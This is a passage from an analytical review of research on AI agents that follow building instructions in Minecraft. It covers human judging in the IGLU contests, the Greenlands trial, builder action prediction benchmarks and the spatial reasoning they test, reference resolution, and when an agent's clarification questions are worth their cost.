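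The proposal for the second contest again promises a final evaluation with people, but Kiseleva and colleagues do not describe its design. By the time the contest opened, the organisers had decided to award the prizes by automatic score. Their retrospective ranks the building teams by F1 and reports no human judgements. In their 2023 paper, Mohanty and colleagues list the collection tool, the dataset and sample programs for clarifying questions as their contributions, but not human judging of agents. The organisers published the human trial of the 2022 agents a year later, in *IDAT*.

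| | Plan for 2021 | 2021 votes | Trial of the 2022 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | At least five | Three | 45 paid assignments |
| What they did | Build with an agent | Watch pairs of videos | Instruct two agents in turn |
| Agents | Best three in each task | Best two Builders | Best two Builders and the sample Builder |
| Judgement | A score | A vote | A vote and comments |
| Effect on the ranking | Decides it | Same order as the automatic score | None reported |

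### Votes on paired videos

The 2021 judges compared pairs of agents on a series of instructions from recorded dialogues. Each episode began with the earlier part of a dialogue and the structure built so far, and the last message asked for something not yet built. The judges saw the instruction and a video of each agent's response, then voted for the agent they thought had done better. They did not know which team had made which agent.

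Kiseleva and colleagues report an average vote rate of 0.88 for Hybrid Intelligence and a "Krippendorff's disagreement score of 0.56", but they do not define that score. Krippendorff's alpha, which the organisers later used for clarity labels, measures agreement as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Two judges who each picked Hybrid Intelligence at random 88 per cent of the time would agree on 79 per cent of the instructions.

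The 0.56 may be alpha itself under the wrong name, or it may be the ratio, in which case alpha is 0.44. It cannot be the plain share of cases in which two judges disagreed. If 12 per cent of the votes went to the other team, that share could be at most 24 per cent, even if a lone judge cast every one of those votes. The two possible meanings lead to similar results, assuming that all three judges voted on every instruction:

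| Meaning of 0.56 | Alpha | Agreement between two judges | Instructions with a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.56 | 91% | 86% |
| Observed ÷ expected disagreement | 0.44 | 88% | 82% |

The judges therefore usually agreed on which agent was better. It is harder to tell how well the result holds for other instructions, because the organisers did not publish how many instructions they used.

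The vote rate measures how often the judges preferred an agent, but not how good it was. Suppose an instruction asks for four blocks, and one agent places a single correct block while the other places none. A sensible judge would vote for the first agent, although it left out three-quarters of the structure. If this happened on every instruction, that agent would have a vote rate of 1, whereas two perfect agents would each get about half the votes.

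For the same reason, an agent that is slightly better on nearly every instruction wins nearly every vote, so the large majority for Hybrid Intelligence is compatible with the small gap in completion rates, 0.365 against 0.34.

The completion rate counted only the best moment of an episode, while the judges could also see what an agent did before and after it. They still preferred Hybrid Intelligence, so its lead in the automatic ranking may not have come entirely from the scoring rule. But its agent took only colours from the text, and the right colour is probably the easiest thing to notice in a short video. The organisers published no reasons for the votes, so readers cannot check whether colour decided them.

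### Games with the 2022 agents

For the second trial, the organisers built Greenlands, a platform that connects a person in Minecraft with an agent. The person plays the Architect and the agent plays the Builder. According to *IDAT*, a game goes as follows:

1. The person enters a code that selects an agent and a task.
2. The person flies around a world that shows the target structure on one side and the agent's building zone on the other. Compass directions mark the zone.
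3. The person compares the two, types an instruction and ends the turn.
4. The agent receives the current blocks and the whole chat, and acts until it declares its turn finished or runs out of steps.
5. The person checks the result and writes another instruction, which may be a correction.
6. The game ends when the person accepts the structure or decides that the agent can no longer complete it.

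Each agent acted in GridWorld, where it had trained, rather than in Minecraft, whose physics differ slightly. Greenlands copied the resulting blocks into the person's Minecraft world.

Each worker played two games with different agents, in random order, and then chose the better agent and commented on both. The agents appeared only as "Agent 1" and "Agent 2". Both games had the same starting blocks and the same target, drawn at random from the contest's test set. The second agent may have received better instructions because the worker had already practised describing the target, but the random order spread this advantage among the agents.

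In the 2021 trial, both agents responded to exactly the same words, while in the Greenlands trial they had the same target but the person's words depended on what each agent did. A person might give a capable agent one long instruction after another, but spend most of a game trying to get a weaker one to move a single block.

Greenlands was also a harder test than the leaderboard. For the leaderboard, each agent attempted 96 tasks twice, and the environment placed all the earlier blocks correctly before each attempt. In Greenlands, a misplaced block stayed in the zone unless the agent removed it, and the next instruction might refer to that block.

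### Where the two rankings differ

The organisers tested the agents of Happy Iglu and FelipeB, with the sample Builder as a control. They left out Chuang's agent, which had come third in the contest. The win and loss figures come from *IDAT*:

| Agent | F1 in the contest | Games | Preferred | Not preferred | Share preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Iglu | 0.254 | 30 | 17 | 13 | 57% |
| FelipeB | 0.178 | 32 | 13 | 19 | 41% |
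| Sample Builder | 0.150 | 28 | 15 | 13 | 54% |

Happy Iglu's agent came first in both the contest and the human evaluation, but the order of the other two was reversed. FelipeB's agent had beaten the sample Builder in the contest, but workers who played with both preferred the sample Builder by 9 to 6. Workers preferred Happy Iglu's agent to FelipeB's by 10 to 7, but to the sample Builder by only 7 to 6, even though that pair had the widest gap in F1.

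The organisers write that the results "suggest a correlation" between human preferences and the automatic scores, but add that the findings may not generalise. The evidence for a correlation is very weak. The human and F1 rankings agree on two of the three pairs of agents, and a random ordering would agree with the F1 ranking at least that well half the time.

The evidence that the rankings differ is just as weak. If workers had no real preference between FelipeB's agent and the sample Builder, one of the two would still win by at least 9 to 6 about 61 per cent of the time. If they had none between Happy Iglu's agent and FelipeB's, one would win by at least 10 to 7 about 63 per cent of the time. Happy Iglu would have needed to beat FelipeB by 13 to 4 for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If people really prefer Happy Iglu's agent 59 per cent of the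 time, as they did in these 17 pairs, a trial would need about 250 pairs to have a good chance of detecting that preference. These calculations assume that the votes were independent, but one worker may have completed several of the 45 assignments.

Workers had to choose one agent even if both were useless, which pushes the results towards a tie. For example, if both agents failed completely in half the pairs and workers picked at random in those cases, a 70 per cent preference for one agent in the remaining pairs would appear as 60 per cent overall. The organisers recommend that future trials let people say they have no preference.

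### What the players complained about

The comments are more informative than the votes. After reviewing them, the organisers concluded that no agent had met the players' expectations or completed a task. Happy Iglu's agent was therefore preferred in 17 games without finishing a structure in any of them. Thirty unsuccessful games rule out anything close to reliable building, but they don't rule out occasional success, since an agent that completes one structure in 20 has about a 21 per cent chance of failing 30 times in a row.

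The organisers published four lightly edited comments on each agent that they considered representative. Players described all three agents as sometimes unresponsive, in that an agent could end its turn without placing a block, whatever the person had typed. Agents also sometimes followed only part of an instruction, for instance by using the right colour in the wrong place. One player found that the sample Builder could not turn and kept building in one direction.

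Happy Iglu's agent could break blocks as well as place them, but it sometimes deleted blocks right after placing them. When one player asked for three blue blocks, it built them in the wrong direction. When the player asked it to correct the mistake, it began to build and destroy blocks at random. The organisers noticed a similar decline in the other agents, which followed instructions best in the first few turns.

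The leaderboard could not have revealed this problem, because its tasks never required an agent to repair its own mistakes. One plausible cause is that the agents had seen few scenes like the ones they created. The sample Builder's language module also did not receive the blocks as input, so if the policy put a block in the wrong cell, the module could hardly interpret "move that one to the left".

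A person can usually fix an unclear instruction by adding the missing detail after seeing the result. A second message often did not help these agents, which suggests that unclear wording contributed little to some of their failures. The games could not show whether questions from the agents would have helped, because the agents were silent Builders.

Players cared about location. One complained that the sample Builder had placed the three requested red blocks on the wrong side of the zone. It is unclear whether the contest's F1 score would have penalised this, because *IDAT* describes the score in two incompatible ways. Its discussion of the human trial says the automatic measures make no allowance for shifts in position, but the algorithm in its appendix searches for the position in which an agent's changes best match the target.

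The comments also cast doubt on the contest's published precision and recall. Under the usual definitions, those figures imply that FelipeB's agent made fewer than half as many changes as its tasks required, yet two of the four printed comments describe it as placing a lot of blocks. The algorithm in the appendix may explain the difference, because it swaps the two names. It defines "precision" as the correct changes divided by the size of the target, and "recall" as the correct changes divided by the changes the agent made. If the contest's program did the same, FelipeB's agent made roughly twice as many changes as required, and Happy Iglu's about 1.25 times as many. Happy Iglu would then have won by placing fewer surplus blocks rather than by building more. The F1 scores are the same either way.

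### Judges who know the target

A judge who has only the instruction can tell whether a building fits the words, but not whether it matches what the instructor wanted. If the instructor built a blue row but didn't mention the colour, this judge should accept a red row as readily as a blue one, while a judge who knows the target would reject the red one. The judge who has only the instruction would also miss a typing mistake, such as "east" for "west".

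Kiseleva and colleagues mention instructions and videos when describing the 2021 votes, but they do not say that the judges saw the target structure. If the judges did not see it, their votes show which of two agents followed the instructions better, but not which came closer to the intended structure when the instructions allowed several.

The Greenlands players wrote their own instructions for a target the organisers had assigned, so they knew what they wanted the agent to build. A player who saw a red row could look back at the chat and realise that the message had not mentioned a colour. That player could tell whether the agent had disobeyed or guessed wrongly. The F1 score does not show this difference, and a judge with only the instruction cannot see it. All 12 printed comments describe faults in the agents and none mentions an incomplete instruction, though people may be slow to notice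 gaps in their own messages.

The organisers asked players which agent was better, not which building was closer to the target, so the votes do not directly measure whether an agent worked out what the player intended. A player might prefer an agent that responded to every message over one that ignored most of them but left more correct blocks.

Greenlands recorded a more direct answer by requiring players to state, when they ended a game, whether the agent had built the target successfully. *IDAT* gives no count of these answers, although the organisers' conclusion that no agent completed a task implies few or no successes. The platform also kept a full log of each game, so researchers could calculate an F1 score for both final buildings in each of the 45 pairs and check whether the player had preferred the one with the higher score. This would test the automatic measure far better than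 comparing the average scores of three agents.

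## Later experiments on following building instructions

Later, several research groups stopped requiring agents to walk, climb and look around, which had hampered them in the contests, and tested only which blocks a program would place. The main study is *BAP v2* (2025), by Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues. Their best model scored 53.0 out of 100 on recorded human dialogues. It rarely got a colour wrong, but it often placed the wrong number of blocks or put them in the wrong cells.

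### Predicting the Builder's next blocks

The test goes back to 2020, when Prashant Jayannavar, Anjali Narayan-Chen and Julia Hockenmaier turned the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus into a task called Builder Action Prediction. Each test item is a moment in a recorded game at which the human Builder placed or removed blocks. A program receives the conversation and the building so far, and must predict what the Builder did next. For each action, it names a cell and either a colour to place there or a removal, which gives 7,623 possible actions. It does not have to move an avatar.

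The score leaves out any block that the Builder placed and took away again in the same turn, such as a support for a floating block. What remains are the net actions, and a prediction is correct only if the type of action, the colour and the cell all match:

net-action F1 = 2 × matching net actions ÷ (net actions predicted + net actions of the human Builder)

The 2022 contest used the same formula for a single task, but an agent there could also lose points by failing to reach a cell. The contest then averaged the scores, weighting each task by the number of changes it required, while net-action F1 pools the counts from all turns before dividing. If a model places 40 blocks where 4 were wanted, all 36 surplus blocks are added to the pooled total, but the contest would still give the task a weight of 4. Net-action F1 also uses one human Builder's response to one turn as its reference, rather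 than the Architect's finished target.

The small neural network of 2020 scored about 21. Early in 2024, Madge and Poesio built Builders and Architects from large language models in *Large Language Models as Minecraft Agents*. Later that year, two other teams nearly doubled the 2020 score. In *Nebula*, Chaturvedi, Thompson and Asher (2024) trained Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open language model, on the corpus, and it scored 39.2. In *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation for Situated Action Generation*, Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2024) got their best score, 39, without training a model. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4o the three most similar turns from the training data, with the human Builder's actions.

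Chalamalasetti and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B, but their version scored only 19. One likely reason is that Nebula, the model Chaturvedi and colleagues trained, received the whole game up to the point of prediction. On 254 turns in which the Architect and Builder had discussed an instruction at some length, a variant of Nebula scored 34.9 with the full discussion and 31.1 with only the latest instruction, the one before it and the actions in between. In the 2022 contest, team FelipeB's Builder also did best with the entire available history.

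### Faults in the recorded answers

People chat and build at the same time, so a recorded action is not always a sensible response to the message before it. Jayannavar and colleagues had annotators judge, for all 1,616 test items, whether it was clear what to build and whether the Builder had built it. Two trained students judged each item that began with blocks on the board, and an expert settled their disagreements. The expert alone judged the items that began with an empty board.

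In 418 items, about a quarter of the test, it was not clear what to build. Some Builders had moved blocks without a new instruction. Others had started too early, for instance after an Architect asked for a rectangle "to the right of that" without giving its size or colour. In another 192 items the instruction was clear but the structure was wrong, often because a message had interrupted the Builder halfway. If a correct structure followed directly, the researchers used it as the answer, which repaired 149 items. They removed the other 43 and all the unclear ones, leaving 1,155 items.

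Chalamalasetti and colleagues had looked for mistakes automatically. They found that in 23.3 per cent of turns the Builder placed a block and then removed it, and they argued that such turns unfairly lower a model's score. This is probably an overestimate of the problem, because some of those blocks must have been supports for floating ones, and a placement and its removal cancel out when only net actions count.

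### When several placements are correct

An Architect who types "place a red block on the ground" at the start of a game may not care where it goes. The 2019 game let the Builder build the target structure anywhere in the zone and in any orientation. But under the original net-action F1, a model scored 0 if it placed the block in a different cell from the human Builder.

The annotators found 84 items of this kind in the cleaned test, all of them on an empty board. For these, Jayannavar and colleagues introduced what they call a fairer F1:

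1. Take the structure that the model built.
2. Slide it across the floor and turn it in steps of 90 degrees, keeping it inside the building zone.
3. For each position, count the blocks that someone would have to add or remove to get the human Builder's structure.
4. Keep the position with the lowest count and calculate the ordinary net-action F1 there.

If the Architect asked for an orange U-shape of three by three blocks, any such shape on the ground now scores 1, but a red one still scores 0.

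The procedure resembles IGLU's maximal intersection but avoids two of its weaknesses. It counts surplus blocks as differences, whereas IGLU's measure ignores them, and it applies only where a person has judged that the instruction leaves the position open. The blue row on the west side of the yellow stack, which earned full reward under IGLU's formula, would score 0 here because the board already has blocks on it and the instruction specifies the side.

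The program is still imprecise. "Put a tower in a corner" has four correct answers, but if an item is on the list of 84, the program accepts a tower anywhere on the floor. For the other 1,071 of the 1,155 items, or 93 per cent, only the human Builder's structure counts as correct. Jayannavar and colleagues argue that a clear instruction usually has only one meaning, given the blocks on the board and the Builder's viewpoint.

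Chaturvedi and colleagues dealt with corners more precisely. They generated 1,368 simple instructions for an empty board and wrote a small test for each shape and location. A tower, for example, is a set of blocks in one column with no gaps, and it is in a corner if it stands in any of the four. Nebula built the right shape 73 per cent of the time and always chose the right colour. But when it built the right shape and the instruction named a location, it put the shape in the right place only 38 per cent of the time. It placed 56 per cent of the towers correctly, 30 per cent of the rows and 2 per cent of the diagonals.

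Chaturvedi and colleagues had fairly objected that net-action F1 counts only one Builder's choice as correct. But Nebula still put most of its structures in the wrong place even when any valid corner counted as correct, so the metric's strictness alone does not explain the models' poor results.

### Colour, number, shape and position

Jayannavar and colleagues added four partial scores to the overall one. The type score checks only how many blocks the model placed and how many it removed. The colour score also requires the right colours. The location score checks the cells but ignores colour. The shape score is computed after sliding and turning the changes into the best-fitting position, as above, but here for every item.

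The five buildings from the earlier example show how these scores work. The target is a row of four blue blocks on the east side of the stack.

| Building | Type | Colour | Location | Shape | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue row, east | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red row, east | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue row, west | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three blue blocks, east | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
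| Blue rows, both sides | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The red row gets full marks for location, so a reader can see that only the colour was wrong. The contest's single score could not show this.

On the cleaned test, the three models that Jayannavar and colleagues compared scored as follows, out of 100:

| Score | Network from 2020 | Nebula | Llama-CRAFTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 27.3 | 47.0 | 53.0 |
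| Type | 65.2 | 80.4 | 82.4 |
| Colour | 62.4 | 79.2 | 81.2 |
| Shape | 36.3 | 59.8 | 62.4 |
| Location | 27.7 | 47.7 | 53.8 |

The cleaner data and the fairer F1 together raised the 2020 network's score from 21 to 27.3 and Nebula's from 39.2 to 47.0, without changing how the models work.

Llama-CRAFTS, the team's own model, falls 47 points short of a perfect score, and the partial scores give a rough breakdown. It loses about 18 points for placing or removing the wrong number of blocks, only one more for colour, and another 19 for arranging the blocks wrongly relative to one another. The last nine are for changes that would have matched in a different position or orientation. The true loss from bad arrangement is probably larger, because some blocks match by accident when the program moves them.

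Jayannavar and colleagues conclude that spatial reasoning is the main bottleneck. That seems right, but placing the right number of blocks is a bigger problem than their summary suggests. Chaturvedi and colleagues saw the same weakness in Nebula. When they asked it to put "a block" on top of a structure, it passed 74.2 per cent of the time, and most failures came from placing several blocks. When they accepted any number of blocks, as long as all were on top, it passed 97.2 per cent of the time.

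The models also do much better at the start of a game. Llama-CRAFTS scored 80.3 on an empty board and 49.4 when the board already had blocks on it.

### Teaching a model left and right

Architects in the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus usually describe positions from the Builder's point of view. "To the left of the red one" refers to different cells depending on which way the Builder is facing, and Nebula's input did not include that direction. IGLU's instructions are easier in this respect because they use compass directions.

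The corpus is also small, with 3,709 training items. Jayannavar and colleagues therefore wrote a program that plays both roles and generates dialogues. At each turn it does the following:

1. It chooses the next block or shape, and usually an existing block to describe it by.
2. It puts the Builder somewhere with a clear view of that block.
3. It works out the direction from the Builder's viewpoint and fills in a template, such as "put a yellow block behind the orange one". Occasionally it leaves out a detail and adds a question and an answer that supplies it.
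4. It generates the Builder's actions, including any temporary supports.

They made three sets of these dialogues. In the first, the Architect asks for single blocks that form no particular shape. In the second, the blocks gradually form rows, squares and similar shapes. In the third, the Architect asks for a whole shape at once. The three sets added about 37,600 training items to the human data. The team had already expanded the human data to 14,836 items by changing words and colours and rotating scenes.

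The table shows how versions of Llama-3-8B scored with different training data and input:

| Training data | Extra input | Human dialogues | Single blocks | Shapes, block by block | Whole shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (Nebula) | None | 47.0 | 33.3 | 49.5 | 31.9 |
| Human and generated | None | 47.8 | 43.8 | 75.5 | 54.9 |
| Human | Builder's position | 47.6 | 32.0 | 49.7 | 32.2 |
| Human and generated | Builder's position | 52.5 | 82.3 | 93.4 | 84.9 |
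| Human and generated (Llama-CRAFTS) | Position and current blocks | 53.0 | 82.2 | 92.3 | 83.7 |

Extra training and information about which way the Builder was facing each did little alone to improve the model's score on the human dialogues, but together they raised it by 5.5 points. Adding a list of the current blocks raised the score by only half a point, perhaps because the model could already infer most of the scene from the record of earlier actions.

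Nebula's score of 33.3 on single blocks is surprisingly low for such simple instructions. The model had been trained on difficult human conversations but had not learned to place one block beside another from a given viewpoint. After training on program-generated dialogues, its gain on human dialogues is better evidence of general learning than its higher scores on the generated test dialogues, which came from the same program and templates as the training ones.

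In the printed examples, Llama-CRAFTS could copy a red ring in blue but still had difficulty positioning lines. When an Architect asked for a diagonal line of four blocks inside a ring, from top left to bottom right, it built a line along the top edge and put one more block outside the bottom right corner. Another Architect asked for a second line like an earlier one, in different colours. Llama-CRAFTS built a diagonal in the correct colours, but on the wrong side and in reverse order, and scored 0 overall.

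Madge and Poesio (2024), in *A LLM Benchmark based on the Minecraft Builder Dialog Agent Task*, show that prompting also matters. They tested Llama-3-70B, a larger model, on generated instructions without special training. Having it reason step by step before answering raised its accuracy at placing a block next to an existing one from 82.0 to 95.8 per cent. For positions described only by reference to the grid, accuracy rose from 43.0 to 76.5 per cent. Without the reasoning, the model often failed to work out one of the three coordinates. But on rows, towers, cubes and rectangles, reasoning raised the score only from 59.0 to 60.3, so placing one block and building a whole shape seem to be separate problems.

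### What "the green block" refers to

Many instructions refer to something already in the scene. Chalamalasetti and colleagues found a pronoun such as "it" or "those" in 47 per cent of their test instructions, and GPT-4o got only about a quarter of these right. It did no better on instructions with spatial words, and got 18 per cent right among instructions that named a shape or an everyday object.

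To study such phrases directly, Madge, Camilleri and colleagues (2025) had two professional linguists mark up about 100 dialogues from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus for *MDC-R*. Every block in the scene has a label, and the linguists recorded which blocks each phrase refers to. They marked 7,600 phrases.

Builders and Architects often refer to things that did not exist a moment earlier. Once a Builder has placed seven orange blocks in the right pattern, the pair can call them "the 7". One Architect announced a plan for "a gate with a bell" before the Builder had placed anything. Later in the same game, "the bell" referred to particular blocks.

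The same words can also mean different things to the two players. One Architect used "the green block" for a whole tower of eight green blocks. The Builder first took a phrase about the eighth block to mean the top block of that tower, then asked the Architect. In another game the Architect said "right", the Builder asked "my right?", and the Architect replied "Now your left, sorry". For such cases, Madge and colleagues told the linguists to record what the speaker meant, not how the listener interpreted it.

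Even experts found this hard. On five dialogues with about 400 phrases, two annotators reached a preliminary score of 0.43 on kappa, an agreement measure related to Krippendorff's alpha. In many of the disagreements, the annotators chose slightly different sets of blocks, so they probably agreed on the rough meaning of a phrase more often than the score suggests.

Madge and colleagues then gave Qwen2-VL, a model that handles text and images, 423 of the phrases, each with the preceding dialogue and a picture of the scene. The model had to draw a box around the blocks that the phrase referred to. The overlap between its box and the correct one averaged 30.4 per cent of the area that the two covered together, compared with 10.8 per cent for a box around the entire picture. The model did worse with longer dialogues and with phrases for a single block, where only a fifth of its boxes reached 50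 per cent on this measure.

These scores do not transfer directly to Builders like Nebula, which receive coordinates instead of pictures. A model could also interpret "the top yellow one" correctly and still draw its box slightly too high. But a Builder that picks the wrong referent for "it" will build in the wrong place even if it interprets "left of" correctly. Net-action F1 would count a wrong referent and a misinterpreted "left of" alike as location errors.

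### What one recorded answer shows about intention

In the original test, a model scored well on an unclear instruction only if it made the same guess as the human Builder, who could not see the target either. Matching that guess does not show what the Architect wanted. Jayannavar and colleagues removed the unclear items, which made the rest easier to interpret. If the words and the scene allow only one structure, and annotators agree that the Builder built it, it is very probably the one the Architect intended.

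A low score is therefore better evidence that the model failed than it was in the IGLU contests, where the instruction itself might have been unclear. Llama-CRAFTS lost nearly half the available points on instructions that people had judged clear. Some of those instructions may have been less clear than they seemed, because the annotators also judged the Builder's structure, and an ambiguous sentence can seem obvious once someone has acted on it. Jayannavar and colleagues do not report a score for a second human Builder.

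The cleaned test leaves out incomplete instructions, so it cannot show how a model handles them. The corpus could be used to test this because its Architects worked from assigned targets. When an Architect asked for a rectangle without giving its size, researchers could look up the rectangle in the target and compare it with the model's guess. Net-action F1 compares the guess only with what the Builder did.

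### Open-ended instructions and newer models

Results for newer models come from other tests. *MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 723 construction instructions that deliberately leave details open, such as "Build an arch bridge." A program checks each building against rules for material, shape, size, stability and order of work rather than against a stored target, so any structure that satisfies the rules passes. The agents act inside Minecraft, so some failures may come from difficulty with control rather than from misunderstanding the instruction.

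| Checks passed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 84.5% | 92.7% | 70.4% | 97.8% |
| Shape | 55.8% | 53.4% | 50.3% | 99.2% |
| Size | 68.1% | 77.0% | 52.8% | 91.7% |

The models date from 2025 and have newer successors. They again do worse on shape than on material, which is the closest equivalent here to colour. The human column, which IGLU lacked, shows that people can satisfy these instructions almost every time. Lee and colleagues suggest a subset of 25 tasks for human evaluation, so the human figures may rest on few buildings.

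Models can do better when they describe a shape in code. In *VoxelCodeBench* (2026), where models write programs that build shapes from small cubes, GPT-5 got 87.9 per cent of the shapes right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 80.4. Gemini Pro got only 19.5 per cent, apparently because it could not use the programming interface properly. A low building score can reflect trouble with the answer format as much as poor spatial understanding.

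Neither of these benchmarks uses IGLU's instructions, and BAP v2 doesn't either. Chalamalasetti and colleagues left out IGLU's games because they believed an AI agent had played the Builder, although people had played both roles. These scores therefore don't directly measure how well a current model would do on the contest's tasks.

The rules in *MineCEraft* also test something different from IGLU's targets, since they accept every literal reading that meets the engineering requirements. If someone asks for an arch bridge and has a low, wide one in mind, a tall, narrow one also passes.

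## Later experiments on whether asking improves the building

The competitions never tested whether an answered question leads to a better building. In *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*, Mehta, Teruel and colleagues (2023) tested this on IGLU's multi-turn games and found almost no gain. Each instruction in their test required 3.40 blocks on average. Their Builder matched 1.26 of them without asking, and 1.29 when it could ask and got truthful answers. Other researchers have studied when a Builder should ask, mostly without giving it an answer to build from.

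### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a Builder has all the information it needs about the row of four blocks except the colour, and blue and red are equally likely. If it guesses, its F1 score is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so it averages 0.5. If it asks and gets a correct answer, it scores 1. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for a question is less than 0.5 on the same scale. If the scene makes blue 90 per cent likely, guessing blue averages 0.9, so asking is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than 0.1.

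Real Builders also make other mistakes, which lowers the value of an answer. Let p be the chance that the best guess is right, and c the F1 score the Builder would get if it knew the colour. A wrong colour scores 0, so the rule becomes:

ask if cost < c × (1 − p)

In *Aligning Predictive Uncertainty with Clarification Questions in Grounded Dialog*, Naszádi, Manggala and Monz (2023) trained a Builder that scored about 0.34 on clear instructions from IGLU's multi-turn games. The table compares a Builder at that level with a perfect one.

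| Colours the writer may have meant | Chance that the best guess is right | Highest cost worth paying: perfect Builder | Highest cost worth paying: Builder with an F1 of 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six, equally likely | 17% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Two, equally likely | 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Two, one of them 90% likely | 90% | 0.10 | 0.034 |

The value of asking also depends on which detail is missing. Building a row of three blocks when the writer wanted four scores 0.857, as does the reverse. If both lengths are equally likely, a guess averages 0.929, so a perfect Builder should ask only if the penalty for the question is less than 0.071. Asking about the colour raises the expected F1 score seven times as much as asking about the length, regardless of which matters more to the writer.

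*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) uses a general version of this calculation, called expected regret. For each thing the speaker might want, the calculation finds how much worse the chosen action is than the best one, then averages these losses, weighted by probability. For the two colours, this gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

In one experiment on how people behave, 118 people read scenes such as a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask for clarification. Ratings were about 20 points higher with some uncertainty than with none. They were no higher with three options than with two, although a third cabinet raises the chance of a wrong guess from a half to two-thirds, so people seem to react more to whether there is any doubt than to how much. When a mistake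 would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door, ratings rose by another 4.5 points.

IGLU did not penalize questions. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) does, in a separate block-building task called Build What I Mean. A model earns 10 points for a correct structure and loses 10 for a wrong one. It may ask one question per trial, but loses 5 points for asking. In a pilot without this penalty, models asked about almost every incomplete instruction, so the researchers could not tell real uncertainty from a general tendency to ask.

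Under this scoring, a guess that is right with probability p scores an average of 20p − 10 points. *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (2026), which describes an agent for this task, gives the average for asking as 20a − 15, where a is the chance of building correctly after an answer. If an answer guarantees success, the agent should ask whenever its guess has less than a 75 per cent chance of being right.

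When the number of blocks is missing, this agent's best guesses, such as copying the height of a neighbouring stack, are right about 65 per cent of the time. A guess is worth 3 points on average and a question up to 5, so the agent asks. But if it built correctly only 85 per cent of the time after an answer, a question would be worth 2 points and guessing would be better. When both the colour and the number are missing, the agent uses its one question to ask about the colour, because colours are harder for it to guess.

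### Help taken from the stored target

Mehta and colleagues removed walking and vision from the IGLU task. Their Builder was BART-base, a small language model that read the dialogue and a description of the blocks in words, and replied with positions such as "2 left 1 up 3 higher". A program that knew the target played the Architect. It could offer four kinds of help by filling a gap in a prepared sentence:

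- the region where a block belongs ("Place the block in the top left region")
- how many blocks to place
- the direction in which to move the Builder's first attempt
- how many blocks in that attempt were wrong

To decide when to ask, the Builder first made a prediction from the instruction alone. Separate models, without access to the target, then predicted the content of each kind of help, and the Builder made a new prediction using each one. If any predicted help changed the number of blocks the Builder placed by more than a set amount, the Builder asked the matching question (for example, "What quadrant should the block be placed in?"). The program used the target to answer.

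The table shows the results when the Builder received accurate help on every instruction, when it used its own guessed help, and when it asked questions. The reward is the maximal intersection, so higher is better. Distance measures how far the blocks were from the nearest target block, with a penalty for placing the wrong number of blocks, so lower is better.

| Help | Reward, accurate help | Distance, accurate help | Reward, guessed help | Distance, guessed help |
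|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 12.64 | – | – |
| Region | 1.39 | 11.64 | 1.38 | 10.62 |
| Number of blocks | 1.32 | 18.93 | 0.92 | 29.13 |
| Direction | 1.66 | 11.66 | 1.74 | 5.10 |
| Number wrong | 1.46 | 16.18 | 1.67 | 11.39 |
| Answer to a question | 1.29 | 13.07 | – | – |

Mehta and colleagues report that asking improved performance, but the reward rose by only 0.03 and the distance got worse. Individual rewards varied so much (standard deviation about 1.5) that a difference of 0.03 over 1,238 test items could easily be chance. The average rewards and average numbers of blocks give a rough F1 score, with shifts allowed, of 0.423 without questions and 0.429 with them. On that measure, asking would be worthwhile only if the penalty for questions, averaged over all instructions, were below 0.006. The experiment did not penalize questions, and the paper does not report how often the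 Builder asked.

Accurate help on every instruction had a larger effect. Help with directions raised the reward by 32 per cent, but the Builder still matched only about half of the blocks it should have placed. It moved its blocks in the direction it was told only 62 per cent of the time. A Builder that cannot follow "look left" gains little from asking where to look, even if it asks at the right time. The 2019 corpus paper had predicted that artificial Builders would have trouble understanding answers.

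Even this larger gain probably did not come from learning what the Architect wanted. The Builder did better with guessed directions than with true ones, although only 30 per cent of the guesses were right, compared with about 25 per cent for picking one of the four directions at random. Mehta and colleagues suggest that accurate help sometimes required large changes that confused the Builder, while guessed help tended to confirm or slightly adjust its first attempt. But nearly random directions give little information about the target, so much of the improvement may have come from training the Builder with an extra sentence, or from letting it revise a first attempt. The paper reports no control in which a Builder was trained in the same way but given an empty sentence, which would have shown how much of the improvement did.

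The way the Builder chose its questions had two further weaknesses. None of the four kinds of help concerned colour, so it could not have asked "Which color blocks?" Because the trigger counted blocks, the Builder also would not have asked a question when it was certain that an instruction called for four blocks but unsure where to put them.

### Choosing the moment to ask

In *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions*, Shi, Feng and Lipani sorted all 4,904 messages from the human Builders in the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus into eight types. They trained a model to predict whether the Builder would build, ask for clarification or type something else. The test included 163 moments when the Builder asked for clarification, and the model recognised 64 per cent of them.

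The model also predicted questions at many moments when the human Builder did not ask one. The published percentages imply about 309 predicted questions. The human Builder asked a question in 104 of those cases, built in 70, and typed something else, such as a greeting or a request for feedback, in 135. A Builder using this model would therefore ask about three questions for every one that a human Builder also asked at the same point.

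When Shi, Feng and Lipani trained one model both to build and to decide when to ask, its building score fell from 35.0 to 28.4 out of 100. The model wrote no questions and received no replies, so the drop is evidence only of the difficulty of learning two tasks at once, not of harm from asking. During the test, the model also saw the human Builder's earlier actions, which makes these scores higher than other models' net-action F1 scores would suggest.

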